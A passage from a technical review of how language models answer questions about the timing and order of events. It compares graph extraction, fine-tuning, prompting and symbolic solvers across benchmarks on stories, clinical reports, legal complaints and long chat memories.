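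The benefit was small in an independent test. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports results on TDBench, a benchmark of factual questions about time in a different style from TGQA's. TG-LLM got 41.0% right and Llama-2-13B got 37.0%, a gap of 4 points, compared with 17 points between TG-LLM and prompted Llama-2-13B on TGQA. Two newer general models, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B, got 58.4% and 69.3% on TDBench without special training. Since the questions are factual, the scores may partly reflect what each model remembers.

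### Why these stories are easy to translate

To translate a TGQA story into a graph, a model mostly has to find each year and attach it to the event mentioned nearby. For example, John Thompson's story gives his year of birth in its first sentence, which begins "Once upon a time in the quaint town of Weston". Another story introduces a wedding with the words "In the year 1920". GPT-3.5 had instructions to include every fact when it wrote the stories, so a story and its graph should contain the same events with the same dates.

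The example about Mira is harder, although it has only three sentences. It begins with the last event, and the reader has to infer when she rented the studio based on when she gave it up. TGQA's stories probably contain few passages like this, because the prompt gave GPT-3.5 the facts in chronological order and the model was unlikely to rearrange them.

Listing the end of each event separately also removes the difficulty of judging whether one event had ended before another began, which caused most errors on the passages by Sakhawat and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had to state an event's end whenever the graph contained one. Since TGQA records only years, a model never has to decide whether something ended in March or April.

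For texts without dates, the procedure is to ask GPT-3.5 for the order of events and train on that. But TGQA, TimeQA and TempReason all supply dates, so the results don't show how well this works. Xiong and colleagues also suggest checking graphs against general knowledge, for instance that a person's lifespan should fall within a normal range. This could catch a death dated before a birth, but not most wrong dates for a marriage or a job.

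### Fine-tuned and in-context translation

Xiong and colleagues rejected in-context translation because it made mistakes and included irrelevant events, but they don't report how often this happened. They also don't score in-context and fine-tuned translation on the same stories, so their results can't show how much better the fine-tuned translator was.

The fine-tuning also relied on in-context translation. TimeQA and TempReason have no correct graphs to train on, so GPT-3.5 wrote them from worked examples, a list of the people and relations in the questions, and a list of the dates in the passage. GPT-3.5 then tried to answer the dataset's questions from each graph, and a person checked the ones it got wrong.

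Their example of this process, about the Northern Irish politician Knox Cunningham, shows why the checks were necessary. The prompt contains ten dates and an instruction to use them in a timeline of his positions. The timeline includes his marriage in 1935, which isn't a position or one of the ten dates. It has no entries between 1954, when he joined a district council, and his death in 1976. But the question is what position he held from May 1955 to April 1956. A model that relied on this timeline might answer that he was still a councillor.

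So on these two datasets, the fine-tuned model learned from in-context translations that had been checked. Some of its advantage may come from the hints and corrections, which a prompted model could also use.

Other studies compare fine-tuning and prompting more directly, although none tests exactly the same task. For everyday activities, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning small models worked far better than prompting them. The gap is much smaller when the prompted model is stronger. On the OmniTemp news summaries, DeepSeek-R1 with Eirew and colleagues' prompts did about as well as the much smaller Gemma 3 that Homburger and Bar fine-tuned to label all the pairs together. DeepSeek-R1 scored about four points below the Gemma 3 version that labelled one pair at a time. The two studies may not have used exactly the same test articles. Eirew and colleagues consider prompting a viable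 alternative to trained models, especially for kinds of text that nobody has annotated.

Fine-tuned models have particular trouble with unfamiliar kinds of text. Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*, studied the first step of translation, finding the time expressions and events in a text. They fine-tuned three older models on news sentences and compared them with prompted models. The table shows F1 for time expressions, with partial credit for incomplete ones.

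| Model | News sentences | Whole news articles | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Small (24B), prompted | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

RoBERTa is far smaller than Mistral Small but did better on news, including whole articles, which were longer than anything it had trained on. On clinical notes, which have their own abbreviations and ways of writing dates, its score fell 24 points, while Mistral Small's fell only two. The worked examples in Mistral Small's prompt also came from the news, so it had no special preparation for medicine. A translator fine-tuned on TGQA could have the same weakness as RoBERTa on short stories or diaries.

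Prompting worked much less well for events. On the clinical notes, the prompted models missed between two thirds and four fifths of the events the annotators had marked. The annotators defined events broadly, so that even "the hospital" could count as one, and some of the omissions reflect this definition. Fine-tuning on annotated clinical notes could teach a model the definition, which is hard to convey fully in a prompt.

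### Stronger models

Yang and colleagues also compared trained and untrained methods on TGQA. TCR-Agent, which used GPT-5.4 without further training, got an exact match of 91.4%, and their trained model, TCR-Former, got 91.9%. Both are about 12 points above TG-LLM, and the half-point between them is negligible. TCR-Former had an advantage because its training texts included stories from TGQA.

These scores don't show that GPT-5.4 needed a graph. GPT-4 had reached 84.8% without one, and Yang and colleagues give no result for GPT-5.4 on TGQA with a plain prompt. The benchmark may also now be too easy to reveal differences between strong methods. TCR-Agent's F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers, was 96.6, so some of its remaining errors were probably differences in wording.

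Their own benchmark is harder and allows a better comparison, because they ran the same graph method on small models with and without fine-tuning. The table shows the share of answers that two other language models judged correct.

| Model | TCR-Agent, prompted | TCR-Agent, fine-tuned | TCR-Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.8% | 60.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 60.1% | 67.4% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.2% | not tested | not tested |
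| GPT-5.4 | 70.4% | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning raised the small models' scores by six to seven points. Qwen-3-8B was still one to three points behind the larger models, which were only prompted, and Qwen-2.5-7B was eight to ten points behind. The small models were trained to imitate answers that GPT-5.4 had produced with the same method. The training and test questions used the same five templates, so the gain might be smaller on other kinds of questions.

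The improvement extended beyond reading. In a sample of 200 answers from Qwen-3-8B, fine-tuning reduced mistakes about when events started and ended from 8.4% to 5.9%, broken chains of events from 9.9% to 7.4%, and wrong applications of a rule from 13.0% to 9.2%. Each change is only five to eight answers.

TCR-Former beat GPT-5.4 by about five points, but it doesn't write a graph. A small model reads the passage and fills 128 slots with internal numbers. Each slot is intended to represent one event, and its numbers also encode the event's time. Qwen-3-8B then receives the slots along with the passage and the question. Removing the small model and its slots lowered the score from 75.7% to 58.6%. The structure seems to have helped, but people can't read the slots to check for wrong dates, as they could with a written timeline.

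Fine-tuning still helps small models translate text into graphs, but it is no longer a reason to choose one over a strong prompted model, at least for texts with dates. These studies don't include a model as strong as GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to write graphs, so they don't show whether training would improve its translations. Training might help most with stories told in relative time, where strong models still make reading errors. But it would require correct graphs for those stories, and generating stories from dated facts doesn't provide them.

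Efficiency is another reason to train a small model. On Qwen-3-8B, TCR-Former took 62% less time per question than TCR-Agent and wrote about 44% fewer tokens, because it didn't have to write out a graph and then check it.

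## Experiments with supplied graphs and exact solvers

Researchers can locate a failure by replacing one part of the process with something more reliable. A model that answers much better when given a finished graph was probably having trouble reading the story, while one that improves much more when software draws the conclusions was probably having trouble with inference. Either replacement usually changes other things too, such as the length of the input or the wording of the answers.

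### Relations added by other software

Su, Howard and colleagues tested whether language models could use graphs built by older extraction programs in *Fusing Temporal Graphs into Transformers for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2023). They used CAEVO, which also supplied Madaan and Yang's training graphs, to find events and their relations, and SUTime to convert time expressions into calendar intervals. They then wrote the relations into the passage as tags.

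Suppose the question is what position George Washington held between 1776 and 1780, and the passage mentions that Congress created the Continental Army on 14 June 1775. That date comes before the period in the question, so the program puts "before" tags around it. Other dates get tags such as "after", "includes" or "overlap". The answer is probably near an "overlap" tag, or between a "before" and an "after".

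The table shows exact-match scores with and without the tags. The researchers fine-tuned LongT5, a small model. They gave ChatGPT eight worked examples in the prompt and no extra training.

| Model | TimeQA-Easy, plain | TimeQA-Easy, tagged | TimeQA-Hard, plain | TimeQA-Hard, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5 | 55.4% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 54.0% |
| ChatGPT | 41.6% | 43.2% | 25.0% | 30.4% |

ChatGPT answered 500 questions from each part. With the tags, it got 8 more right on the easy part and 27 more on the hard part. The tags help more on the hard part because the dates in those questions rarely match the dates in the text, and with the tags the model doesn't have to compare them.

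The best version of the tags recorded only how each date in the passage relates to the date in the question. It left out events, so it needed SUTime but not CAEVO, and a story without dates would get no tags. The improvement therefore came from comparing dates in advance, which is a small piece of inference.

Su and colleagues also used a graph neural network, which passes information along a graph's links, to add the full graph, including events, to LongT5's internal representations. This lowered the score on TimeQA-Hard from 49.9% to 49.0%, and on a version with questions reworded by people from 45.3% to 34.3%. They examined 20 hard questions that the tagged version got right and the graph-network version got wrong. In all 20, the graph-network version had failed to connect a date in the text with the date in the question.

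Su, Howard and Bethard (2025), in *Transformer-Based Temporal Information Extraction and Application*, reviewed later work and found no system that answered questions from such extracted graphs alone. Researchers use the graphs to supplement the text. One likely reason is that a typical graph records an event as a single word, such as "resigned", without saying who resigned from what. TG-LLM, the fine-tuned system by Xiong and colleagues, is a partial exception because it answers from a timeline without seeing the story, but that timeline contains complete facts rather than single words.

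### Correct facts instead of an article

*Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) came closer to isolating inference. It introduced TempReason and tested its questions with different inputs. In one condition, the model got the Wikipedia page of the person or organisation the question was about. In another, it got a short, randomly ordered list of the relevant facts with correct dates. When the question was which team Lionel Messi played for in May 2020, the list included "FC Barcelona from 2005 to 2021".

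| Model | L2, article | L2, facts | L3, article | L3, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.5% | 47.5% | 17.0% | 49.5% |
| T5, fine-tuned | 14.8% | 82.6% | 19.7% | 78.2% |

Giving ChatGPT the correct facts raised its score by 39 points on L2 and by 32.5 on L3, so most of its failures with the article seem to have happened before it had to compare any dates. But it still missed half the questions when it had a list of about five correct facts, so it was also bad at inference. After fine-tuning, T5, a small Google model, answered about four in five of the same questions correctly.

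Part of the gain is probably unrelated to reading, because the list shows each possible answer in the exact wording of the reference, while an article may use another name or omit the fact. T5's partial-credit F1 on L2 was 20 points higher than its exact-match score with articles, but less than five points higher with the list.

Some errors that models made when given the correct facts were clearly errors of inference. One list showed that Hirofumi Yoshimura was mayor of Osaka until March 2019 and governor of Osaka Prefecture from April 2019, but an improved version of T5 answered that he was mayor in July 2019. This model got 80.5% of the questions right when several facts applied within the same year, compared with 86.9% when only one did.

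*post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that stores facts in a graph and retrieves some of them to answer a question. Its developers gave Gemini 3.6 Flash, a recent model, the same stored graph with the dates either shown or hidden. On 133 questions about time, accuracy rose from 51.9% with the dates hidden to 93.2% with them shown, with 55 answers improving and none getting worse. Gemini could usually draw the right conclusion once it had the dates. The result doesn't show that a graph is better than the original text, because hiding the dates removes information that many of the questions need.

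### Handing the inference to software

In the opposite kind of experiment, the language model reads the text and writes either a program or constraints for a solver, and software then does the inference. *On the Temporal Question-Answering Capabilities of Large Language Models Over Anonymized Data* (2025) lists planners, constraint solvers and logic solvers among the tools that researchers have connected to language models.

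For the passage about Mira, the model could number the months and write:

- course: start = 1, end = 5
- studio rental: end = 8, end − start = 5
- show: start = 9

The solver works out that the rental started in month 3. To find how long the course and the rental overlapped, the model also has to translate the question into a formula, the earlier end minus the later start. The software then calculates min(5, 8) − max(1, 3) = 2 months.

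STAIR, the rule-based program by Dai and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way:

1. It turns the text into records with a subject, a relation, an object, a start and an end. Fixed rules do this where they can, and a language model does the rest.
2. It tries to recognise the question with fixed rules. If that fails, the language model rewrites the question as a formal request, such as "the employer after X". The software rejects any output that includes an answer.
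3. Software picks out the matching record and copies the answer from it.
4. If no record fits, or several conflict, the program tries to repair the request or the records. If that fails too, the language model answers the question itself.

Dai and colleagues compared STAIR with NeSTR, in which the model also writes records but draws the conclusions itself. The table shows exact-match scores.

| Model and method | TimeQA-Easy | TimeQA-Hard | TempReason-L2 | TempReason-L3 |
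|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NeSTR | 85.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, STAIR | 93.3% | 76.9% | 87.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, NeSTR | 93.7% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, STAIR | 96.6% | 84.0% | 89.1% | 96.2% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, STAIR removed about two thirds of the errors on TempReason-L2 and four fifths of those on TempReason-L3. Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker model, gained 17 points on average, compared with 6 for GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that small models make many inference errors even when the dates are easy to find.

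The comparison doesn't isolate inference perfectly, because STAIR's rules also do some of the reading, and copying an answer from a record avoids mistakes in wording. Wording can't explain much of the gain, though, because Qwen's F1 on TempReason-L3 rose by 18 points, nearly as much as its exact-match score.

TimeQA-Hard was more difficult for the software. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, about a fifth of all questions, and 76% of questions about what came after a given date, reached the last step, where the language model answers alone. Removing this step lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 70.0%.

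### What a solver guarantees

An exact solver guarantees that its answer follows from the records and the formal question. It also gives the same answer every time, and a person can check which record the answer came from. *TLEX* (2024) presents a method for turning a temporal graph into a timeline and proves it correct. The method marks where the graph allows more than one order, which would be useful for stories without dates.

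These guarantees don't ensure that the answer is correct for the passage. The model may have recorded a wrong date, left out an event or misunderstood the question, and the solver can't detect such errors.

A question can be ambiguous even when the dates are clear. The historian Jaroslav Pelikan, from the NeSTR example, moved from Valparaiso University to Concordia Seminary in 1949. If someone asks where he worked between 1948 and 1951, STAIR gives only the job that overlaps the period most, which is Concordia, with two years to Valparaiso's one. NeSTR's rule would include both. Software can apply either rule perfectly, but it can't use logic to determine which one the person meant.

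Solvers can also detect contradictions, but a wrong graph may not contain any. Suppose the model records that Mira's rental started in June but leaves out that it lasted five months. The graph then has the course from January to May, the rental from June to August and the show from September. Nothing conflicts, so the solver infers that the course and the rental didn't overlap. If the model had also recorded the five months, the solver would have detected a contradiction, because June to August is only two. The solver can therefore catch this kind of error only if the passage gives the same information in two ways and the model records both.

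Even with three events, a model can make many mistakes that a consistency test would miss. Three events form three pairs, each with thirteen possible relations, so there are 13³ = 2,197 possible networks. Of these, 409 are consistent, meaning that three intervals can be arranged to satisfy all three relations. If one network is correct, the other 408 are wrong but still pass the test. A network chosen at random would fail 81% of the time, but models don't make mistakes at random. Most of DeepSeek's complete networks in the matrix experiment were consistent.

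A better check compares the graph with the passage. *Question Answering as Programming for Solving Time-Sensitive Questions* (2023) introduced QAaP, which checks that the extracted information is faithful to the text. This should catch an invented date, but a real date attached to the wrong event is harder to catch because both appear in the passage.

### A perfect solver in a failing system

Tran (2026) argues in *Temporal Reasoning Is Not the Bottleneck* that language models fail at questions about time because they represent the text badly, not because they reason badly. In Tran's system, Llama-3-70B turns the text into a graph of events and constraints, and a symbolic engine derives the answer. The system also calculates an inconsistency signal from contradictions in the graph and an estimate of the model's uncertainty. When the signal is high, the system looks for more evidence or changes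 the graph.

The table shows accuracy on four datasets. The first two supply the facts in a structured form. The questions in TimeX-NLI are about explicit time expressions, and those in TRACIE are about events that a story only implies.

| Method | Synthetic | TempReason-L1 | TimeX-NLI | TRACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B alone | 56.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| Symbolic engine alone | 100% | 100% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
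| Both, without the signal | 100% | 100% | 68.4% | 50.3% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 75.1% | 50.2% |

The symbolic engine produced the perfect scores from which Tran concludes that reasoning works when the structure is correct. Those scores show that the questions revealed no bugs in the engine, but they are not evidence about the language model's inference. The language model scored 56.3% and 46.8% on the structured data. If reading were its only problem, it should have done well there, since it had no story to interpret, but it did slightly worse on TempReason-L1 than on TRACIE.

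TempReason-L1 is also a poor test of graphs, because it has no events. Its 4,000 test questions ask for the date a certain number of years and months before or after another date. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned T5 answered all of them correctly without a solver, while ChatGPT scored 30.5%. The language model's low score on these questions in Tran's experiment suggests that it made arithmetic mistakes, which are inference errors.

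The results on TRACIE don't show much either way. All four methods scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The full system's accuracy was 50.2%, and all 249 of its errors were a "no" where the answer was "yes". These figures imply about 500 questions, roughly half with the answer "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would produce the same pattern.

Tran suggests that the system never put the implied events into its graph, so it had nothing to contradict. This is plausible and would count as a reading error, but a fault in the translation software, or a rule that answers "no" by default, would have the same effect. Language models can answer many of the questions in TRACIE. When Kim and Hwang gave GPT-4o pairs of opposite questions from it, the model answered both correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

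The most useful result is on TimeX-NLI, where the full system scored 20 points higher than Llama-3-70B alone, and 6.7 of those points came from the inconsistency signal. When the text states its times explicitly, a misread time may conflict with the others, which gives the system an inconsistency to repair. On TRACIE, Tran acknowledges, the signal stayed low even when the answers were wrong, because the reasoning was consistent with a faulty graph. The TimeX-NLI baseline may be unusually weak, though, because GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored 86% without a graph in Kim and Hwang's tests on what appears to be the same dataset.

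### How errors in a graph add up

Some questions need several entries from the graph. To decide whether Mira's rental lasted longer than her course, for example, a model needs the start and end of both. If each entry is correct with probability $p$, the question needs $k$ entries, and the inference succeeds with probability $q$, the accuracy is

$$p^k \times q.$$

If a question needs four entries, each right 90% of the time, and inference succeeds 98% of the time, the expected accuracy is $0.9^4 \times 0.98 = 0.643$, or about 64%. A question about the order of two moments needs only two entries, so its expected accuracy would be about 79%.

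Suppose the model gets 60% of the four-entry questions right when it answers directly. To match that, the graph method needs

$$p = \left(\frac{0.60}{0.98}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.885,$$

so its entries have to be right about 88% of the time. An exact solver would lower this only to 88.0%. It would raise accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6%, while improving the entries from 90% to 95% would raise it to 80%. A solver is worth much more to a model that is bad at inference. If the model drew the right conclusion only 60% of the time, its accuracy would be 39%, and a solver would raise that to 66%.

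The formula assumes that errors in different entries are independent, but they often cluster. One mistake about a flashback may lead a model to misplace both the start and the end of an event, and in the passages by Sakhawat and colleagues, many of the errors often involved a single event. The table shows how clustering changes the result when entries are still right 90% of the time on average.

| How the errors fall | Accuracy with four entries |
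|---|---|
| No two errors affect the same question | 59% |
| Errors are independent | 64% |
| The two entries for each event are right or wrong together | 79% |
| All four entries are right or wrong together | 88% |

Clustering therefore raises average accuracy, because when several errors affect the same answer, fewer answers are wrong. But the wrong answers are less evenly spread, so someone who asks ten questions about a misplaced event may get ten wrong answers, which will probably agree with one another.

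The formula also assumes that any wrong entry leads to a wrong answer, which is too pessimistic for many questions. If the model dates the start of Mira's rental to April instead of March, it will still correctly answer that the rental overlapped the course, but it will get the length of the overlap wrong. A yes-or-no answer based on a wrong graph can also be right by luck. If half of the answers based on wrong graphs were right, the 64% would become 82%.

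### Why some studies find reading errors and others find inference errors

The studies seem to disagree about what goes wrong, but they gave models very different tasks.

| Study | Input | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Puzzles with stated relations | Wrong inferences made up at least half of each model's logical failures |
| Dai and colleagues | Short texts, mostly with explicit dates | Handing the inference to software removed many errors |
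| Tan and colleagues | Articles or correct dated facts | ChatGPT did far better with the facts but still missed half the questions |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | Stories, mostly without dates | Models rarely had the correct premises for the relations they got wrong |

The puzzles leave almost nothing to misread, so testing models on them can reveal few reading errors. In the stories, labelling a pair takes only a few comparisons once a model has worked out where each event belongs, which leaves little room for error at that step.

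Many of the inference errors came from small or old models. Strong models make far fewer of them, so a larger share of their remaining errors on stories probably comes from reading.

Each study's method of classifying errors is also biased toward its own conclusion. The step check used on the puzzles can overcount wrong inferences, and the premise check used on the stories can undercount them, so the errors are probably split more evenly between types than either study suggests.

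Two invented cases show how both findings can be true. As before, each question needs four entries. In the first case, a weak model reads a text with dates. Its entries are right 99% of the time, but it draws the right conclusion only 70% of the time. In the second, a strong model reads a story without dates. As in the earlier example, its entries are right 90% of the time, and it draws the right conclusion 98% of the time.

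| | Weak model, dated text | Strong model, undated story |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 64% |
| Questions with a wrong entry | 4% | 34% |
| Questions with correct entries but a wrong inference | 29% | 1% |
| Accuracy with an exact solver | 96% | 66% |

The two models have similar scores, but a solver would fix most of the first one's errors and almost none of the second one's.

A direct test would have one model answer questions about the same stories from the text, from its own graph and from a correct graph, and have a solver answer from both graphs. The gap between the model's scores on the two graphs would measure how much misreading lowers its score, and the gap between the model and the solver on the correct graph would measure the effect of bad inference. None of these studies ran all of those conditions. The 360 passages by Sakhawat and colleagues already have annotated networks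 that could serve as the correct graphs, once someone has repaired the 32 inconsistent ones.

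## Clinical records and the memory of AI assistants

Drug-safety reviewers need to know which symptom came first, and lawyers need to know whether a claim arrived in time. The texts they work with are messier than most test passages. Conversations with an AI assistant can also run to hundreds of pages, so a model has to find the relevant part before it can put the events in order.

### Symptoms after a vaccination

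In *CRAFT*, He, Arif and colleagues (2026) collected 5,347 reports of health problems after COVID-19 vaccinations from a US government database. They scored models on the 3,166 reports in which symptoms appeared at different times. A typical report has about 100 words and six or seven symptoms. The researchers chose this material because it rarely gives fixed dates, although both reports they discuss in detail contain some.

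The model gets a list of the symptoms with each report, so it doesn't have to find the events. It groups symptoms that began together and orders the groups from earliest to latest. The resulting timeline has no end dates or durations. An exact match requires every group to be right.

CRAFT pairs a generator, which writes the timeline, with a checker. The researchers call the checker constraint-based, but it is a language model following a rubric, not an exact solver. It gives one point for each of these:

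- The format is valid and the groups run from earliest to latest.
- Symptoms that the report doesn't mention are in a separate last group.
- Every symptom appears exactly once.
- Symptoms in the same group occurred around the same time.
- The order of the groups follows the cues in the text.

If the score is below three, the generator gets feedback and tries again, up to four attempts in total. A timeline can therefore pass without either of the last two points.

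The table shows exact-match scores. The last column is from a variant of the system that starts with a differently worded prompt.

| Model | No checker | CRAFT, first attempt | CRAFT, up to four attempts | Other prompt, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3% | 26.9% | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.7% | 27.5% | 28.0% | 26.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 14.4% | 20.7% | 20.9% | 20.2% |
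| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 36.6% | 37.1% | 40.1% |

The checker seems to help three of the four models, but nearly all of the gain for Llama and MedGemma appeared on the first attempt, before the generator had received any feedback. The researchers attribute this gain to the checker's software correcting formatting errors. A version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties supports this explanation, because it barely changed for either model, which means they put the symptoms in no better order than before.

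Only GPT-4.1 gained much from the feedback itself. With the other prompt, GPT-4.1 almost matched CRAFT's final result in a single attempt, and Claude exceeded it. When that variant then edited its timelines in response to the same checker, its scores fell to 31.1% for GPT-4.1 and 36.0% for Claude. CRAFT also led a system with a simpler checker by only about one point or less.

Feedback can make a correct timeline wrong. In one report, a boy had chest pain and felt tired on a Saturday, and on the Monday a hospital found heart inflammation and high troponin, a sign of heart damage. Claude correctly sorted these into two groups on its first attempt. It then received feedback from a different checker, which the researchers tested for comparison, to merge the groups, then split them, then merge them again. The fourth attempt was the last, so the final answer wrongly had the groups merged.

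The reference timelines are also open to question. GPT-4o mini drafted them, and two human reviewers accepted 90% of the drafts for the scored reports without changes. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, matched the final timelines only about 40% of the time at best. Many reports probably allow more than one reasonable timeline, and reviewers may simply accept a plausible draft. If so, the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o mini.

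The generator's instructions add to this doubt because they specify the symptoms' "sequence of appearance in the clinical notes", which is narration order. In one example, the quoted part of the report mentions shingles and then memory loss without indicating which came first, but the reference timeline puts them in separate groups, in the order of mention. A benchmark with many labels like this would reward models for treating narration order as event order, a shortcut that leads to errors on flashbacks.

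### Contradictions in hospital records

*Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency* (Kougia, Sedova and colleagues, 2024) tested five early models on discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. For each pair of events, each model answered five yes-or-no questions, one per temporal relation. A model could contradict itself by answering yes to several relations for one pair, or by giving relations that can't all hold among three events.

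The table shows results for Llama 2 70B, which answered the five questions either in one reply or one at a time. In the last row, an exact solver changed the answers from the second row to make them consistent.

| Method | Pairs with exactly one relation | Consistent groups of three | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions together | 71.7% | 82.4% | 0.367 |
| One question at a time | 30.6% | 60.4% | 0.615 |
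| One at a time, then solver | 100% | 100% | 0.549 |

A rule that assumes events happened in the order the text mentions them had an F1 of 0.348, and the more consistent method scored hardly better. Consistency did not indicate accuracy, as was also the case with DeepSeek's answers about stories.

With the solver, precision stayed at 0.549 while recall fell from 0.710 to 0.549. When the model answered yes to several relations for a pair, one of them was often right, which counted toward recall. The solver had to keep only one relation per pair, so the lower F1 mostly reflects the loss of extra guesses. The solver also gave every "yes" the same weight, whereas Eirew and colleagues' solver used votes to guide its choices.

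The solver's rules may also contain a mistake. The published list gives "includes" as its own converse, but if a hospital stay includes an operation, the operation can't include the stay. If the solver used that rule, it would have forced some wrong answers.

As with stories and news, accuracy didn't fall steadily as events got further apart in the text, and specialised models trained on such records did better than prompted ones, with an F1 of up to 0.82. The prompted models are now very old, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current ones.

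### Order and deadlines in legal documents

*LexTime* (Barale, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contains 512 yes-or-no questions about the order of events in US federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Given three worked examples, GPT-4o answered 77.4% correctly, compared with 66.9% on short stories from TRACIE. The complaints mention dates about ten times as often as the stories do, which may have helped. But they also differ in length, vocabulary and the kinds of events asked about, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dates.

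The wording of sentences still led to errors. One complaint says that a woman learned of the misuse of union funds only in March 2021, when an official obtained copies of her expense reports. The official obtained the copies before she learned of the misuse, but the sentence mentions them in the opposite order. Among 100 errors that Barale and colleagues examined, events in subordinate clauses like this one were 84% more common than in the dataset as a whole. Asking for a chain of thought didn't help, and with three worked examples it lowered the average accuracy of the larger models by 3.4 points.

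Newer legal tests don't cover the vaguest cases. *LexKairos* (2026) includes only events that have exact dates and are at least a day apart, because the order of "February 2012" and "5 February 2012" is uncertain. This gives every question a clear answer but leaves out events whose order is uncertain, which are common in stories.

*Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) tests an explicit graph on two legal tasks. A language model extracts dates and the links between them, such as a period that runs from a dismissal, and software does the rest. On LexTime, the method did worse than asking the model directly. It could answer only 18% to 28% of the questions because the extracted graph didn't connect most pairs of events.

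The second task was to decide whether a claim had reached a British employment tribunal in time. The researchers created 427 cases from seven rulings by shifting the start of the time limit one day at a time. They had a small version of Google's Gemma 4 either extract the graph or answer directly.

| Cases counted | Graph and software | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The 286 that both methods answered | 90.2% | 61.2% |
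| All 427, with no answer counted as wrong | 60.4% | 64.6% |

The graph method gave no answer in a third of the cases. When it found the right starting date, it was correct 98.3% of the time, and when it chose the wrong one, it was about as accurate as guessing. This is what the earlier experiments with solvers would predict. The percentages are less certain than a sample of 427 would suggest, because all the cases are variations on seven rulings. The same software also produced the reference answers, so the test can't reveal errors in its legal rules.

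### Conversations stored as dated events

An assistant that talks to someone for months may not be able to reread every conversation before it replies, so developers have it save notes and retrieve the ones that seem relevant. *TReMu* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025) adds dates to these notes. In one conversation, on Tuesday 18 January 2022, a woman mentions a hike "last Fri". The note should date the hike to 14 January, when it happened, not to the day she mentioned it. To answer a question, the model retrieves notes and writes a short Python program to do any calculations.

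The researchers tested this with 600 multiple-choice questions about long conversations. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy. In the first three rows, the model used a chain of thought instead of Python.

| What the model used | Date of an event | Order of two events | Time between two events | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summaries | 51.1% | 49.0% | 26.5% | 41.7% |
| Whole conversation | 67.8% | 74.5% | 49.1% | 61.7% |
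| Dated summaries | 83.3% | 78.4% | 58.5% | 71.5% |
| Dated summaries and Python | 84.5% | 81.4% | 68.4% | 77.7% |

Dated summaries scored 30 points higher than plain ones, mainly because the plain ones seem to have lost the necessary details. The published precision and recall imply that the model called about 367 of the 600 questions unanswerable with plain summaries and about 134 with dated ones, when only 112 were.

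The whole conversation is a fairer comparison, since it contains all the evidence. Dated summaries still did ten points better, but hardly any of that came from questions about order, where they got about four more right out of 102. The largest gain was on dating single events, which involves turning phrases like "last Fri" into dates. Software again helped most when there was something to calculate. Python added ten points on durations and at most three on the other kinds of question.

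Ge and colleagues tested their own system, and GPT-4o both drafted and answered the questions, so an independent test might find smaller gains.

Zep, a commercial memory system, stores conversations in a temporal graph. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports Zep's scores on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Zep got 54.1% of the questions about time right, while another system, Memobase, got 75.9%. But the reported scores come from several test procedures, and the procedure can affect a score more than the choice of system does. Mem0, a third system, scored 49.2% with one procedure and 72.2% with another.

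A more careful experiment replaced only the part of Zep that retrieves memories, using SAGE, the researchers' own graph-based system. Zep's score on questions about time rose to 66.2%, and to 69.0% after a further round of training, so retrieval made a difference of at least 12 points. The evaluation wasn't neutral, because the researchers were testing their own system. It also compared one graph-based method with another, so it doesn't show whether Zep's graph is better than plain text.

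### Retrieval errors and calculation errors

Wang and colleagues also traced the errors of an earlier version of SAGE. It answered 22 of 29 questions about time incorrectly:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Some of the evidence was missing from what the model received | 12 |
| The evidence was there, but the duration was wrong | 7 |
| The evidence was there, but the order was wrong or the model misapplied a word such as "first" | 3 |

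In one duration error, a user had bought running shoes on 10 January, and the laces on another pair broke on 24 January. The system retrieved both dates, but the model answered that 25 days had passed instead of 14, a much larger error than the off-by-one errors common in tests with invented facts. In one order error, the model had the dates for a router (15 January) and a thermostat (10 February) but said the user set up the thermostat first.

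The table makes retrieval look like the main problem partly because the audit assigns each error to the first step that failed. The 12 cases with missing evidence don't show whether the model would have calculated correctly with all of it. The model had all the evidence for at most 17 questions, the ten it got wrong and up to seven it got right, so it failed on at least 59% of those. If retrieval had been perfect and that rate had held for every question, about 17 of the 29 answers would still have been wrong. SAGE's experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and newer reasoning models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

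Retrieval failures caused most of the errors on questions about time in HaluMem, a second benchmark. The researchers picked out questions with words such as "latest", "before" or "how long", and the system got 293 of them wrong. In 271 of these, it had stored the relevant memories but ranked others above them.

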